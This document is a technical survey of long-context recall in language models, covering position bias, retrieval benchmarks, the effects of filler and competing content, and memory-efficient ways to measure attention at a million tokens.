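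A model can also encode where the evidence is and still answer wrongly. In *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) repeated Liu and colleagues' tasks with 100 key–value pairs or 30 passages. They trained a linear probe on the last token's hidden state at each layer of models such as LLaMa3-8B-Instruct to predict which pair or passage contained the answer. In the key–value task, the best layer's probe identified the correct pair almost perfectly at every position, even when the model answered wrongly.

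The probe generally located evidence in the middle at later layers than evidence at the start. In further tests with 35 to 50 passages, the model also tended to answer less accurately when the evidence was in a position that the probe located late. One possible reason is that fewer layers then remain to retrieve the content and turn it into an answer. Lu and colleagues did not intervene on the hidden states to test this. They also note that encoding a passage's position differs from being able to use the passage, so their probe doesn't establish that the model had the answer.

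When recall dips for facts in the middle of the context, the model may still have the information. The STRING experiments support this at longer contexts, since changing only the position numbers improved scores. In a hybrid model, the dip could instead occur because linear layers have overwritten the fact.

Extending the probe to a million tokens would require a small change, from classifying which passage holds the evidence to predicting the evidence's depth as a number. A million-token context holds about 10,000 passages of 100 tokens, and a classifier would need examples with the evidence in each one. Predicting depth would require far fewer examples. Researchers could then compare the probe's error at each depth with the model's recall.

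### Histories of about 400,000 tokens

Realistic tests at 400,000 tokens make it harder to isolate the effect of position. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark from the social media activity of 200 anonymised users, each with a history of about 400,000 tokens. In one set-up, GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.5-Flash read the history directly, in chronological order, and answered personal questions or ranked posts for the user.

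Jiang and colleagues report an average of about 417,000 tokens per query for GPT-5.5, but the usual context is shorter. The average includes two tasks that consist of repeated requests and use about 4 million tokens each, presumably because the count includes the same history several times. The other tasks averaged between 58,000 and 441,000 tokens, partly because each query includes only events before its own date.

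These histories can't show how recall depends on position alone. Early events are also older, and users' preferences change, so a model may be right to ignore early events. Evidence for a lasting preference is also spread across the history. Jiang and colleagues accept such a preference only if it has at least 20 points of support, and one explicit action, such as a like, counts for one point. A correct answer therefore doesn't show which part of the context the model used.

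The benchmark showed lost-in-the-middle failures in a different set-up, where the model repeatedly compressed the history into a short text memory. The model then answered from a few thousand tokens, so the failures arose during compression rather than in attention over 400,000 tokens. If every compression dropped each item with the same probability, the oldest items would be lost most often, so a dip in the middle requires something that protects the early entries.

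Compression also removed details that the full context preserved. When users asked for something they remembered only vaguely, GPT-5.5 scored 48.8 percent with the full history and 6.2 percent with the text memory. A position curve for a product that compresses its history may therefore provide little evidence about the underlying model's long-context recall.

A controlled test at this length would insert the same fact, with no date attached, at different depths of one fixed history that contains no other evidence for it. It would also need a question that the model can't answer from its training.

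### What a position curve can hide

High scores can hide a position bias. Llama-3.2 1B recalled nearly all 64 items in Salvatore and colleagues' combined task, so its recall curve was almost flat. But it tended to begin its answers with items from the start or end of the list, much like the smaller models, and this preference could lead to errors on a harder task. Claude-1.3's perfect key–value scores likewise show only that the task was too easy to reveal a difference between positions.

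Guessing shrinks differences at the other end of the scale. If a model finds the evidence with probability p and otherwise guesses correctly with probability g, its accuracy is

$$p + (1-p)\,g$$

If a model finds 40 percent of the facts at the start of the context and 20 percent in the middle, and guesses on the rest, its accuracy on true-or-false questions is 70 and 60 percent. A 20-point difference in retrieval then looks like 10 points. The SinkProbe pilot had a similar weakness, since its models barely did better than guessing. Knowledge from training has the same effect as a high rate of correct guesses, which is why Liu and colleagues also tested their models without any passages.

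The recency gap can also be zero when recall is strongly U-shaped. A model that scores 90, 60, 60 and 90 percent in the four quarters of the context has the same gap and the same average recall as one that scores 75 percent throughout. Reporting recall in the middle of the context alongside the gap distinguishes the two.

Veseli and colleagues' index for the U-shape includes the middle, but it can drop abruptly to zero. It adds the start's accuracy advantage over the middle to the end's advantage over the middle, and is zero if either advantage is missing. With 60 percent accuracy in the middle and 90 percent at the end, the index is 31 points if accuracy at the start is 61 percent, but zero if it is 59 percent. This rule may cause part of the index's sharp drop beyond half the context window. Their separate figures for the start and the end are more reliable evidence of the shift.

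The number of depths matters more as the context grows. Evenly spaced depths, including both ends, leave the following gaps between test positions:

| Depths tested | Gap at 4,096 tokens | Gap at 131,072 tokens | Gap at 1,048,576 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, as in Veseli and colleagues' study | 2,048 | 65,536 | 524,288 |
| 6, as in *HELMET* | 819 | 26,214 | 209,715 |
| 11 | 410 | 13,107 | 104,858 |

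At a million tokens, an 11-depth test has one position beside the question, and the nearest other position is about 105,000 tokens away, so the test can't show whether recall drops after 1,000 tokens or after 100,000. This is a serious gap for models with short attention windows, because they change from local to long-range retrieval between those two positions. A stretch of poor recall 50,000 tokens wide could also go undetected between any two neighbouring depths.

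Test positions at doubling distances from each end of the context cover the ends much better than the same number of evenly spaced positions. In a context of 1,048,576 tokens, 13 positions reach the middle if the first is 128 tokens from the question and the distance doubles each time. Another 13 measured from the start reach the same middle position, so 25 positions span the whole context. The gaps on either side of the middle are still 262,144 tokens wide, so this design needs some additional positions there. Choosing those at random for each trial would prevent the same stretches from going untested every time.

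Boundaries between documents can add smaller U-shaped curves within the context. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents, the trained model showed spikes of influence at the boundaries, and he argues that each segment has its own U-shape. If recall behaves the same way, a fact in the middle of a document could be harder to find than one at its edge, even at the same depth in the full context. In a test that inserts its fact between documents at some depths and inside them at others, this difference would then look like an effect of depth.

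## Retrieval scores and the content that fills a long context

Few developers publish recall at each position, and for most models the only public evidence about retrieval at a million tokens is an average benchmark score. How much these averages fall with length varies widely between models, so a score at 32K or 128K tokens can be a poor guide to the score at a million. The cause of a fall is also often unclear, because a longer input usually contains more text that resembles the passage the model has to find.

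### What the benchmarks ask

The original needle test plants a sentence in a collection of essays and asks the model a question about it. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) points out that the question shares words with the planted sentence, so a model can find it by literal matching. Many models get near-perfect scores this way and still do badly on harder tasks.

*RULER* (2024) was an early attempt at a harder benchmark than the needle test. *Jamba-1.5* (2024) describes RULER's 13 tasks: eight variants of the needle test, one that follows a chain of variable assignments, two that ask for the most common words in the input, and two that hide the answer to a question among random paragraphs. *RULER* tested 17 models at 4K to 128K tokens. Almost all got worse on the other tasks as the input grew, even when their needle scores were perfect. Some copied arbitrary text from the context or answered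 from what they had learned in training.

RULER's effective length is the longest tested length at which a model's average score exceeds 85.6 percent, the score of Llama-2-7B-chat at 4K tokens. Eight of the 13 tasks are needle tasks, so a model with perfect scores on those needs to average only about 63 percent on the other five to pass.

Effective lengths can also go out of date. *Jamba-1.5* claims an effective length of 256K for two models that mix attention with fixed-size-state layers. Its developers could not reproduce the good scores published for Gemini Pro, which often refused or failed to answer. They suspect that Google had changed the model since the original test, which used a preview version.

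*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes the words that the question and the needle share. In one example, the needle places a character next to the Kiasma museum and the question is who has been to Helsinki, so a correct answer depends on knowledge of where the museum is. GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3 percent on short inputs to 69.7 percent at 32K tokens. Chroma notes that 72.4 percent of the question–needle pairs need outside knowledge of this kind, so the test measures more than the ability to match by meaning.

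*BABILong* (Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues, 2024) tests models with questions that may require several simple facts about people and objects, scattered through up to 10 million tokens of text from books. *HELMET* stops at 128K tokens but uses tasks closer to real applications, such as summarising and answering with citations.

Most of the million-token scores for 2026 models come from a different test, multi-round coreference resolution (MRCR). The model reads a long conversation in which a user repeatedly asks for similar pieces of writing, and must then reproduce a particular one, such as the second poem about tapirs (an example from LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR*). In the eight-needle version, eight requests are the same, so the model has to find them and keep track of their order. The score measures how closely the model's answer matches the right text.

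### From 128K to a million tokens

OpenAI published the following eight-needle scores, in percent, in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) and, for the last two models, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which appeared in September 2026:

| Context length | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K–8K | 97.3 | 98.1 | – | – | – |
| 8K–16K | 91.4 | 93.0 | – | – | – |
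| 16K–32K | 97.2 | 96.5 | – | – | – |
| 32K–64K | 90.5 | 90.0 | – | – | – |
| 64K–128K | 86.0 | 83.1 | – | – | – |
| 128K–256K | 79.3 | 87.5 | 59.2 | – | – |
| 256K–512K | 57.5 | 81.5 | – | 91.5 | 100.0 |
| 512K–1M | 36.6 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 73.8 | 96.3 |

Up to 128K, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 score within three points of each other, and GPT-5.4 is ahead in three of the five ranges. Above 512K, GPT-5.5 scores twice as high. From the 64K–128K range to the longest, GPT-5.4 loses 49 points and GPT-5.5 loses nine. This difference was not apparent in the scores at 32K or 128K. A straight line from the first range to the fifth, extended for three more doublings of context length, predicts 72 percent for GPT-5.5, close to the actual 74, but 78 percent for GPT-5.4, which is 41 points too high.

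The public version of the test has 100 conversations per range, so a score near 85 percent has a standard error of up to 3.6 points. Sampling noise could therefore explain the small differences below 128K and may also be why GPT-5.5 did better at 128K–256K than at 64K–128K, but it can't explain a gap of 37 points.

A threshold makes the comparison worse. If an effective length ended at the first range below 85.6 percent, GPT-5.4 would have an effective length of 128K and GPT-5.5 only 64K, although GPT-5.5 is much the better model at a million tokens. (RULER's threshold applies to its own tasks, but any cut-off near this level would have the same problem here.)

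Scores from 256K upwards are a better guide to the ranking at a million tokens, but still a rough one. Astra leads in the last two ranges, and GPT-5.4 is last of the four OpenAI models in both. But GPT-5.6 Sol is ten points ahead of GPT-5.5 at 256K–512K and level with it in the next range. Opus 4.7 stays behind GPT-5.4, but the gap shrinks from 20 points at 128K–256K to four at the longest lengths.

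Astra's 96.3 percent also shows that scores on this task don't have to fall steeply before a million tokens. A score that high leaves the test little room to distinguish Astra from a better model. OpenAI gives no Astra scores below 256K. The announcement reports each model's highest score across reasoning-effort settings, whereas OpenAI ran its models at one fixed setting for the April table, so small differences between the two sets of scores mean little.

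Scores from different publishers are even harder to compare. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) warns that OpenAI and Anthropic use different reasoning settings for MRCR, and that an independent leaderboard uses its own. Anthropic reported 76 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 at a million tokens, more than twice the score OpenAI lists for that model's successor. Either the newer model got much worse or the tests differed. CodingFleet, which collects such scores, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 84.9 percent for 128K–256K tokens and 26.3 percent at a million. It cites OpenAI's table as the source, but those cells are empty there. The 59-point drop would be the largest of all, but Gemini can't safely be ranked with the other models because the origin of its scores is unclear.

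Two variants of MiniMax M1, an older model, show the opposite of the GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 case. On the easier two-needle version, LLM Stats lists them at 76.1 and 73.4 percent at 128K tokens, and at 58.6 and 56.2 percent at a million. Both lost about 17 points and kept their order. The similar decline is less surprising because they are variants of one model.

OpenAI also reports Graphwalks, a test that fills the context with a list of connections between nodes. In one task the model starts at a given node and explores outwards step by step, and in the other it finds the nodes that point to a given one. F1, the measure used here, penalises both missing and wrong nodes:

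| Task | Model | 256K | 1M | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring outwards | GPT-5.4 | 62.5 | 9.4 | 53.1 |
| Exploring outwards | GPT-5.5 | 73.7 | 45.4 | 28.3 |
| Finding parents | GPT-5.4 | 82.8 | 44.4 | 38.4 |
| Finding parents | GPT-5.5 | 90.1 | 58.5 | 31.6 |

The two models keep the same ranking here. OpenAI's table can't be used to calculate a drop for Claude, because it reports Opus 4.7 at 256K tokens and Opus 4.6 at a million. The losses are larger than on MRCR, but this doesn't necessarily mean that length itself hurts performance more. The graph grows with the input and, as Chroma points out, a larger graph is also a harder problem.

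### Losses with the filler hidden

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to isolate the effect of length. They took problems that models can solve in short form, split each into evidence and a question, and put filler between the two. The problems came from GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and HumanEval (programming). They also created a task in which the model must add three variables from a list of 50.

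With essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite the evidence and question exactly in 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems at 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy fell by 24.2 percent. Du and colleagues call this recitation perfect retrieval. However, the model recited the text in a separate run, when it was prompted to copy it, so the result doesn't establish that the model attended to the evidence equally well while solving the problem.

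Next they replaced the essays with whitespace, which carries almost no information. At 30,000 tokens, Llama still lost 48 points on the summing task and Mistral-7B lost 30 on GSM8K. Finally they hid the filler from attention altogether and kept the position numbers as if it were there. The model could attend to exactly the same text as in the short version, but the evidence was now 30,000 positions from the question. Accuracy fell by at least 7.9 points on every task:

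| Task | Llama, no filler | Llama, 30,000 hidden tokens | Mistral, no filler | Mistral, 30,000 hidden tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summing variables | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| GSM8K | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| MMLU | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| HumanEval | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

One comparison in these results fits poorly with the conclusion that length alone is responsible. On HumanEval, Llama lost 50 points with hidden filler but only 19.4 with visible whitespace. If hiding the filler only removed a distraction, Llama should have lost fewer points with the filler hidden.

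The larger commercial models were also much less affected by whitespace. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o still solved every summing problem, but lost one point on MMLU and seven on GSM8K. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on GSM8K. If length hurts performance in general, it should hurt these models too, although a weak effect could be hard to see in these scores.

In another layout, Du and colleagues put all the whitespace first and kept the evidence next to the question. Llama lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17. Both models use rotary encoding, and the evidence is no further from the question than in the short version, so the whitespace itself must have caused the losses.

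They also propose a remedy in which the model first recites the relevant evidence and then solves the problem in a new, short prompt. With about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's GSM8K score from 35.5 to 66.7 percent. GPT-4o gained up to four points on one of RULER's question-answering tasks. The method is useful whatever the cause of the losses, but the short prompt removes both the essays' content and their length, so the gain doesn't show which caused the losses.

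### Context rot

Chroma's study popularized the term "context rot" for the decline. Chroma has a commercial interest in the finding because it develops search software that lets a model read a few selected passages instead of a long context. The study tested 18 models, running each version of its needle test at eight context lengths and eleven needle depths, and also varied the content.

One experiment used eight needles for each question, some closer to it in meaning than others. At short lengths the better models found them all. As the input grew, they began to miss the less similar ones sooner. A needle's position in the input made no notable difference, unlike in many of the tests that produced position curves.

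Another experiment added distractors, which are sentences that nearly answer the question. For a question about the best writing advice from a college classmate, for example, a distractor gave advice from a college professor. One distractor lowered scores, four lowered them further, and the effect grew as the context got longer. Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a wrong answer confidently. A benchmark that counts only correct answers would score both failures the same.

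When Chroma shuffled the filler's sentences, keeping the words and length the same, all 18 models did better. This was the most surprising result, because one would expect a needle to stand out more in coherent text. The researchers have no explanation, but the result shows that the filler's arrangement can affect retrieval even when its length stays the same.

Chroma also tested models on 306 questions from LongMemEval, using either full chat histories of about 113,000 tokens or extracts of about 300 tokens that contained only what was needed to answer. All the models did much better with the extracts. The extracts remove the need to search, the distractors and the length all at once, so the comparison measures what a user would gain from good search software, but not how much of that gain comes from each change.

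The needle experiments have a similar weakness. Chroma kept the needle and question fixed as it added filler, and concluded that input length was the main cause of the decline. But adding filler also added passages that competed with the needle, because Chroma had chosen the questions from common topics in the filler and written the needles to blend in. For example, a longer collection of essays that often discuss writing contains more passages about writing advice.

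### Neutral, hidden and competing filler

Liu, in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, keeps length and the position of the evidence fixed and changes only the surrounding text. Each input contains a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821." and ends by asking for the river's code. The loss compares the probability of the correct number with its probability when there is no filler:

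$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p_{\text{short}}}{p_{\text{filled}}}$$

Losses are in nats, and a loss of 0.69 nats halves the probability. The neutral filler was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. The competing filler had the same wording as the evidence, with a noun drawn at random from a list of 51 and a number. In the masked condition, Liu hid the neutral filler the way Du and colleagues did, but left the first tokens visible to preserve the attention sink.

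For Qwen2.5-1.5B at 32K tokens, the median losses differ by a factor of more than a thousand. The accuracy figures for neutral and masked filler cover all three kinds of neutral text, and the figure for competing filler covers lengths from 8K to 32K:

| Filler | Median loss, nats | Probability relative to no filler | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, visible | 0.004 | 99.6% | 96–99% |
| Neutral, masked | 1.20 | 30% | 48–54% |
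| Competing | 4.76 | 0.9% | 11–21% |

Liu tested the other four models with neutral filler up to 4K tokens. The filler was also nearly harmless in three of them, but OLMo-2-1B lost 0.57 nats at 2,048 tokens.

Nearly all the damage from competing filler came from sentences that gave the river a different code. At up to 2,048 tokens, inputs without such a contradiction had mean losses of 0.02 to 0.34 nats, depending on the model, and accuracy of 97 to 100 percent. Inputs with at least one contradiction had mean losses of 1.38 to 3.24 nats and accuracy of 25 to 52 percent. Sentences about other nouns made little difference. When Liu deliberately inserted up to five of them, their number explained at most 0.3 percent of the variance in loss.

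These contradictions make the question ambiguous, because the true sentence has the same wording as its rivals and a model has no basis for preferring 4821. At 32K tokens, the input contains about 50 rival codes on average. A model that found all the codes and gave each the same probability would have a loss of about 3.9 nats, which is most of the measured 4.76.

The same explanation can account for losses with a single rival. In 2,048-token inputs, one rival caused a mean loss of 1.37 nats in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A model that gave 93 percent of the probability to one of the two codes, chosen at random, and 7 percent to the other would average the same loss. The experiment shows that contradictions increase the loss, but it is weaker evidence that a model fails to retrieve a fact when the question has only one right answer. Above 4,000 tokens, every competing input contained contradictions, so the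 experiment doesn't test this at long lengths.

### Attention on the evidence as a predictor

Liu also measured attention in the same runs. For each model and set-up, Liu picked the eight heads that attended most to the evidence in the short input, then averaged the share of attention they gave the evidence from the last token of the question. Across five models and 126,473 trials at 512 to 2,048 tokens, the logarithm of this average explained 35 to 58 percent of the variance in loss, while the logarithm of length explained 2 to 8 percent. At 8K to 32K tokens, attention still explained about a third of the variance in each of the two models tested, and length explained 2 to 3 percent.

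The comparison is more biased towards attention than these percentages suggest. The content varied from harmless to contradictory, but length varied only fourfold within each of these ranges, which limited how much variance it could explain. Length could explain more over a range from 512 tokens to a million. In inputs without contradictions, attention explained only 2 to 10 percent of the already small losses, so much of its success may come from showing which of several rival codes the model favoured.

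Liu didn't intervene on attention, so low attention may accompany the errors without causing them. Still, the number of contradictions added little to the prediction once attention was known, as one would expect if contradictions caused errors by drawing attention away.

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the evidence's share of attention fell to about 35 percent, then rose steeply. Filler that is harmless at 32K may therefore still do harm in a longer context. Suppose that at 32K the evidence gets 60 percent of these heads' attention, neutral filler gets 2 percent, and the sink and the question get the rest. With 32 times as much filler and the same attention scores, the evidence's share would fall to 37 percent, just above the 35 percent threshold. If the filler got 3 percent at 32K, the evidence's share would fall to 31 percent, below it. Accuracy at 32K could be perfect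 in both cases.

### Weighing the two accounts

Liu reproduced the masking result on 1,000 MMLU questions with Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, where accuracy fell by 11 to 18 points with 30,000 masked tokens. The result is harder to interpret, because accuracy in the retrieval task fell by 46 points when the filler was masked but did not fall when the same filler was left visible.

Liu attributes the difference to positional gaps. When the filler is hidden, a token in the question can attend to its neighbours and to evidence 30,000 positions away, but to nothing between them. This arrangement never occurs in ordinary training text, where a token that far back always comes with thousands of closer ones. Masking therefore removes one source of difficulty and adds another, so any drop in score it causes can't be taken as the effect of length.

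Whitespace filler sharply lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's MMLU score at 4,096 tokens, but not at 2,048. The model scored 59.1 percent without filler. When filler brought the input to 4,096 tokens, it scored 57.5 percent with neutral text, 53.9 percent with that text hidden, and 36.0 percent with whitespace. The model may handle whitespace badly because a run of thousands of spaces is unusual text.

Du and colleagues' best remaining evidence is therefore their first experiment. It filled the gap with ordinary, visible essays, which are unlikely to contain a rival answer to an MMLU question, and Llama still did much worse at 30,000 tokens. Liu's MMLU tests with neutral text stop at 4,096 tokens, so they can't rule out a real effect of length at 30,000. Liu accepts that length may still harm reasoning even though competition dominates in retrieval.

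The two sets of results are therefore compatible, because a model can find a distinctive sentence among thousands of irrelevant ones and still be worse at using it to solve a problem. Liu's retrieval results come from one synthetic task, models of at most 3 billion parameters and inputs of at most 32,000 tokens. The experiments by Du and colleagues stop at about the same length. Neither set of experiments measures how much harm a million tokens of neutral text would do. Researchers could test this for reasoning tasks by running MMLU with visible neutral text, first at 30,000 tokens, where both masked results already exist, and then at longer lengths.

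### Varying length, competitors and difficulty separately

Natural documents make this hard to study. A longer contract has more clauses that resemble the relevant one, and a question about it may depend on more of them. Length, the number of competitors and the difficulty of the task all rise together. Most of the tests above let at least two of them rise:

| Test | Competing content as length grows | Difficulty as length grows |
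|---|---|---|
| Chroma's needle tests | More text on the needle's topic; the number of added distractors is fixed | The question stays the same |
| LongMemEval, extract against full history | Appears only in the full history | The full history adds a search |
| MRCR, eight needles | Seven identical requests throughout, but more similar ones | The model still picks one of eight |
| Graphwalks | More connections between nodes | A larger graph to explore |
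| Liu, neutral filler | None | The question stays the same |
| Liu, competing filler | More contradictions | The question becomes more ambiguous |

The type of padding can change a test's difficulty. Chroma describes Latent List, a test in which the model must track a fixed number of operations on a Python list. Padding the program with extra operations that cancel out hurt performance more than padding it with print statements. Neither kind of padding changed the answer, but the cancelling operations gave the model more to work through.

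A better test would independently vary input length, the number of similar passages that compete with the target, and the number of facts a question requires. If a document collection has one such competitor for every 3,200 tokens, an input of 32K tokens contains about 10 and an input of a million tokens contains about 320. A test with natural text compares only these two cases. To separate the effects of length and competitors, the test would also need a million-token input with 10 competitors and neutral text for the rest, and a 32K input with 320 short competitors. Running all four inputs with a question that needs one fact, and again with a question that combines two, gives eight conditions.

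If performance falls at a million tokens with only 10 competitors, added competitors can't be the reason. If it falls just as much with 320 competitors in 32K tokens, length isn't needed to explain the loss. Testing the full set of conditions also shows whether the factors reinforce one another, as Chroma's distractor results suggest. Changing one factor at a time from the short, easy case would miss that.

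Distractors must leave only one correct answer, so a second code for the same river should carry a date or place that the question rules out. The filler should be ordinary visible text, with the evidence at the same depth in some runs and at the same distance from the question in others. Reasoning effort should also stay constant, because extra reasoning tokens on long inputs may hide a decline in performance.

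## Measuring attention and activations at a million tokens

Tests of a model's answers can show that recall fell in a long context, but not what changed inside the model. Researchers have published very few internal measurements at a million tokens, mainly because they take so much memory. An attention head has one attention weight for every pair of tokens, so at 1,048,576 tokens its full matrix holds 1.1 trillion entries, or 2.2 TB at two bytes each. The causal mask makes almost half of them zero, but standard software stores the zeros too.

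The table below uses the dimensions of Qwen3-8B, an open Alibaba model with 36 layers, 32 attention heads per layer and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. Its context window is much shorter than a million tokens, but the arithmetic would be the same for a long-context model with these dimensions.

| Stored quantity | 4,096 tokens | 131,072 tokens | 1,048,576 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention matrix, one head | 34 MB | 34 GB | 2.2 TB |
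| Attention matrices, all 1,152 heads | 39 GB | 40 TB | 2,500 TB |
| Hidden states, one layer | 34 MB | 1.1 GB | 8.6 GB |
| Hidden states, all layers | 1.2 GB | 39 GB | 309 GB |
| Keys and values, all layers | 0.6 GB | 19 GB | 155 GB |

An A100, a common data-centre GPU, has 40 or 80 GB of memory. Hidden states are the smaller problem, because few diagnostics need all of them at once. To find the largest activation, a program only needs to keep a running maximum as each layer runs. A linear probe's scores take 4.2 MB per layer, at four bytes per token.

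Researchers also keep to short contexts partly out of habit. Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Stream*, point out that many recent interpretability studies leave contexts of more than 100 tokens to future work. They estimate that storing all of Gemma 3 4B's attention matrices for 100,000 tokens takes 3.84 TB, but their inputs (34 layers, 8 heads and 20 GB per matrix) give 5.44 TB. Most of Gemma 3's layers use sliding windows, so a program that stored only the entries inside the windows would need less than a fifth of the 5.44 TB.

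### Exact shares without the matrix

Models can run at a million tokens because their software never stores the full attention matrix. It uses a fused kernel, a GPU program that combines several steps and keeps the intermediate results in fast on-chip memory. *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) describes a widely used one. The kernel loads a block of queries and goes through the keys and values block by block. For each query, it keeps the highest score m so far, the sum ℓ of exp(s − m) over the scores s so far, and the sum of the values weighted by exp(s − m). When it finds a higher score, it rescales both sums. At the end, it divides the weighted sum by ℓ, which gives the head's exact output apart from rounding.

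The kernel also writes out one extra number per query, the log-sum-exp of its scores:

$$L_t = \ln \sum_{j \le t} e^{s_{t,j}} = m + \ln \ell, \qquad s_{t,j} = \frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The softmax denominator is exp(L_t), so the share of any token j is

$$A_{t,j} = e^{\,s_{t,j} - L_t}$$

Computing the first token's share of each query's attention therefore takes only one dot product per query, or about a million for the whole input, compared with half a trillion for the attention itself. The log-sum-exps, L_t, take up 4.2 MB per head. In models with a learned sink logit, L_t has to include that logit, or the shares come out too large.

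The same method gives a whole passage's share of the attention. Running the kernel again with only the passage's keys gives a second log-sum-exp, and the passage's share is the exponential of the second minus the first. Alibaba used this method to make one of the few internal measurements at a million tokens. It computed how much of the full attention its sparse pattern kept, and adjusted the pattern where the share was too low (*Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report*, 2025).

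Retrieval scores can also be computed without the matrix. A query's largest attention share is 1/ℓ, because the top-scoring token adds exactly 1 to ℓ. A token in the planted fact ranks first if its share equals 1/ℓ.

### Entropy from the mean key

Entropy seems to need every share, but one more run of the same kernel is enough. Since ln A = s − L,

$$H_t = -\sum_j A_{t,j}\,(s_{t,j} - L_t) = L_t - \sum_j A_{t,j}\, s_{t,j}$$

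because the shares add up to one. Each score is a dot product with the same query, so the query can come out of the sum:

$$H_t = L_t - \frac{q_t \cdot \bar k_t}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \bar k_t = \sum_j A_{t,j}\, k_j$$

The mean key $\bar k_t$ has the same form as a head's output, with keys in place of values, so we can compute it by running attention with the keys passed in as the values. In models with rotary encoding, these keys must already be rotated.

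The earlier example with a margin of 12 provides a check. If the background tokens score 0 and the evidence scores 12, L is 14.01 at 1,048,576 tokens. The evidence gets 13.4 percent of the attention, so the mean score is 1.61 and the entropy is 14.01 − 1.61 = 12.4, as before.

With keys of 128 entries, the mean keys take 268 MB per head at two bytes per entry, and a program can discard them once it has computed the entropies. Bfloat16 values can be off by 0.4 percent, or 0.12 for a mean score of 30. That error can exceed the true entropy of a head that gives nearly all its attention to one token, and the computed entropy may even be negative. Keeping the mean key in 32 bits reduces the error.

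*FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues, 2026) avoids the second run with a modified kernel that sums each share times its score as it computes attention. In tests at 2K to 32K tokens, the statistics were 1,000 to 10,000 times more accurate than those from a stored matrix, because the usual software rounds each share to bfloat16 before summing.

They also sort statistics by cost. Entropy, the largest share and the share of a fixed group of tokens need no extra scores. The total attention that each token receives needs a second pass, because the kernel doesn't know a query's denominator until it has seen all the keys. Here is what each measurement requires:

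| Measurement | Extra computation | Memory at 1,048,576 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First token's share, every query | One score per query | 4.2 MB per head |
| Share of a passage, every query | Proportional to the passage's length | 8.4 MB per head |
| Entropy, every query | A second attention run, or a modified kernel | 268 MB per head for the mean keys, or 4.2 MB with the modified kernel |
| Total attention each token receives | A second pass over all scores | 8.4 MB per head |
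| Largest activation | Almost none | One number per layer |

For Qwen3-8B, collecting the statistics used by five published detectors of unsupported answers increased running time by 16 percent at 2K tokens and 1.4 percent at 35K. These figures cover only the answer's tokens, so measuring every token would take longer. The statistics take up 22.5 KiB per measured token across all heads, or about 24 GB for a million tokens.

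Volodichev and colleagues timed single layers at up to 100,000 tokens. At that length, their modified kernel took 387 milliseconds per layer while computing entropy and similar statistics for the last 30 percent of tokens. The faster of two standard kernels took 351 milliseconds without the statistics. If time grows quadratically, a million tokens would take about 40 seconds per layer, or 25 minutes for 36 layers. Standard kernels can run at far greater lengths, and *Longer Attention Span* (2025) timed FlashAttention at up to 160 million tokens. The obstacles to exact measurement at a million tokens are therefore mostly in software. For example, the modified kernel doesn't yet support sliding windows.

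### Sampling queries

Some measurements require a query's full list of attention shares. *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025) counts how many tokens hold 75 percent of a query's attention, which requires sorting the shares, but only for the last token of each context. At a million tokens, one query's shares take up 4.2 MB per head, or 4.8 GB for all 1,152 heads.

The result is exact for that query but may be a poor guide to the others. The model retrieves evidence at the last token of a question, while most tokens in a document don't involve answering one. Nawrot and colleagues explain that several methods for speeding up attention sample recent queries because these often better indicate which tokens matter. Sampling this way helps find evidence but gives poor estimates of averages such as sink mass.

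An average should be estimated from queries sampled at random within each range of positions. A share lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation is at most 0.5, and the mean share over 1,000 random queries has a standard error of at most 0.016. Sampling reduces memory use but not the 25 minutes the model needs to read the whole input.

### Searching for the links that matter

Other methods look for the few token pairs that account for most of the attention. *MInference 1.0* (2024) sorts the attention patterns of long prompts into three types: attention to the first and nearest tokens, vertical and diagonal lines in the attention matrix, and scattered blocks. A vertical line marks a token that many queries attend to, and a diagonal marks queries attending to tokens at a fixed distance. According to *MTraining* (2025), the pattern differs between inputs, and between checkpoints of one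 model on the same input. A pattern found on a short input therefore can't replace a search on the long one.

Stream makes a new search for every input. It groups the tokens into blocks, typically of 32, and looks for the k key blocks that matter most to each query block:

1. Divide the keys into k equal ranges and split each range in half.
2. Score each half by the highest dot product between any query in the query block and any key in the half's first block.
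3. Keep the k best halves, split them again, and repeat until each range is a single block.

Stream then runs the model with only the selected links. It searches for the smallest k at which the model still produces the first two tokens of its original answer. For a fixed k, time grows as T log T and memory as T.

On reasoning texts of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens, Rosser and colleagues removed 97 to 99 percent of the links in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The remaining pattern took 28,000 to 68,000 times less memory than the full matrices. In needle tests with Gemma 3 1B at 1,000 to 20,000 tokens, they removed 90 to 96 percent of the links, and the path from the needle to the answer stayed visible. They say the method can handle 100,000 tokens on consumer GPUs, but their reported results stop at 20,000.

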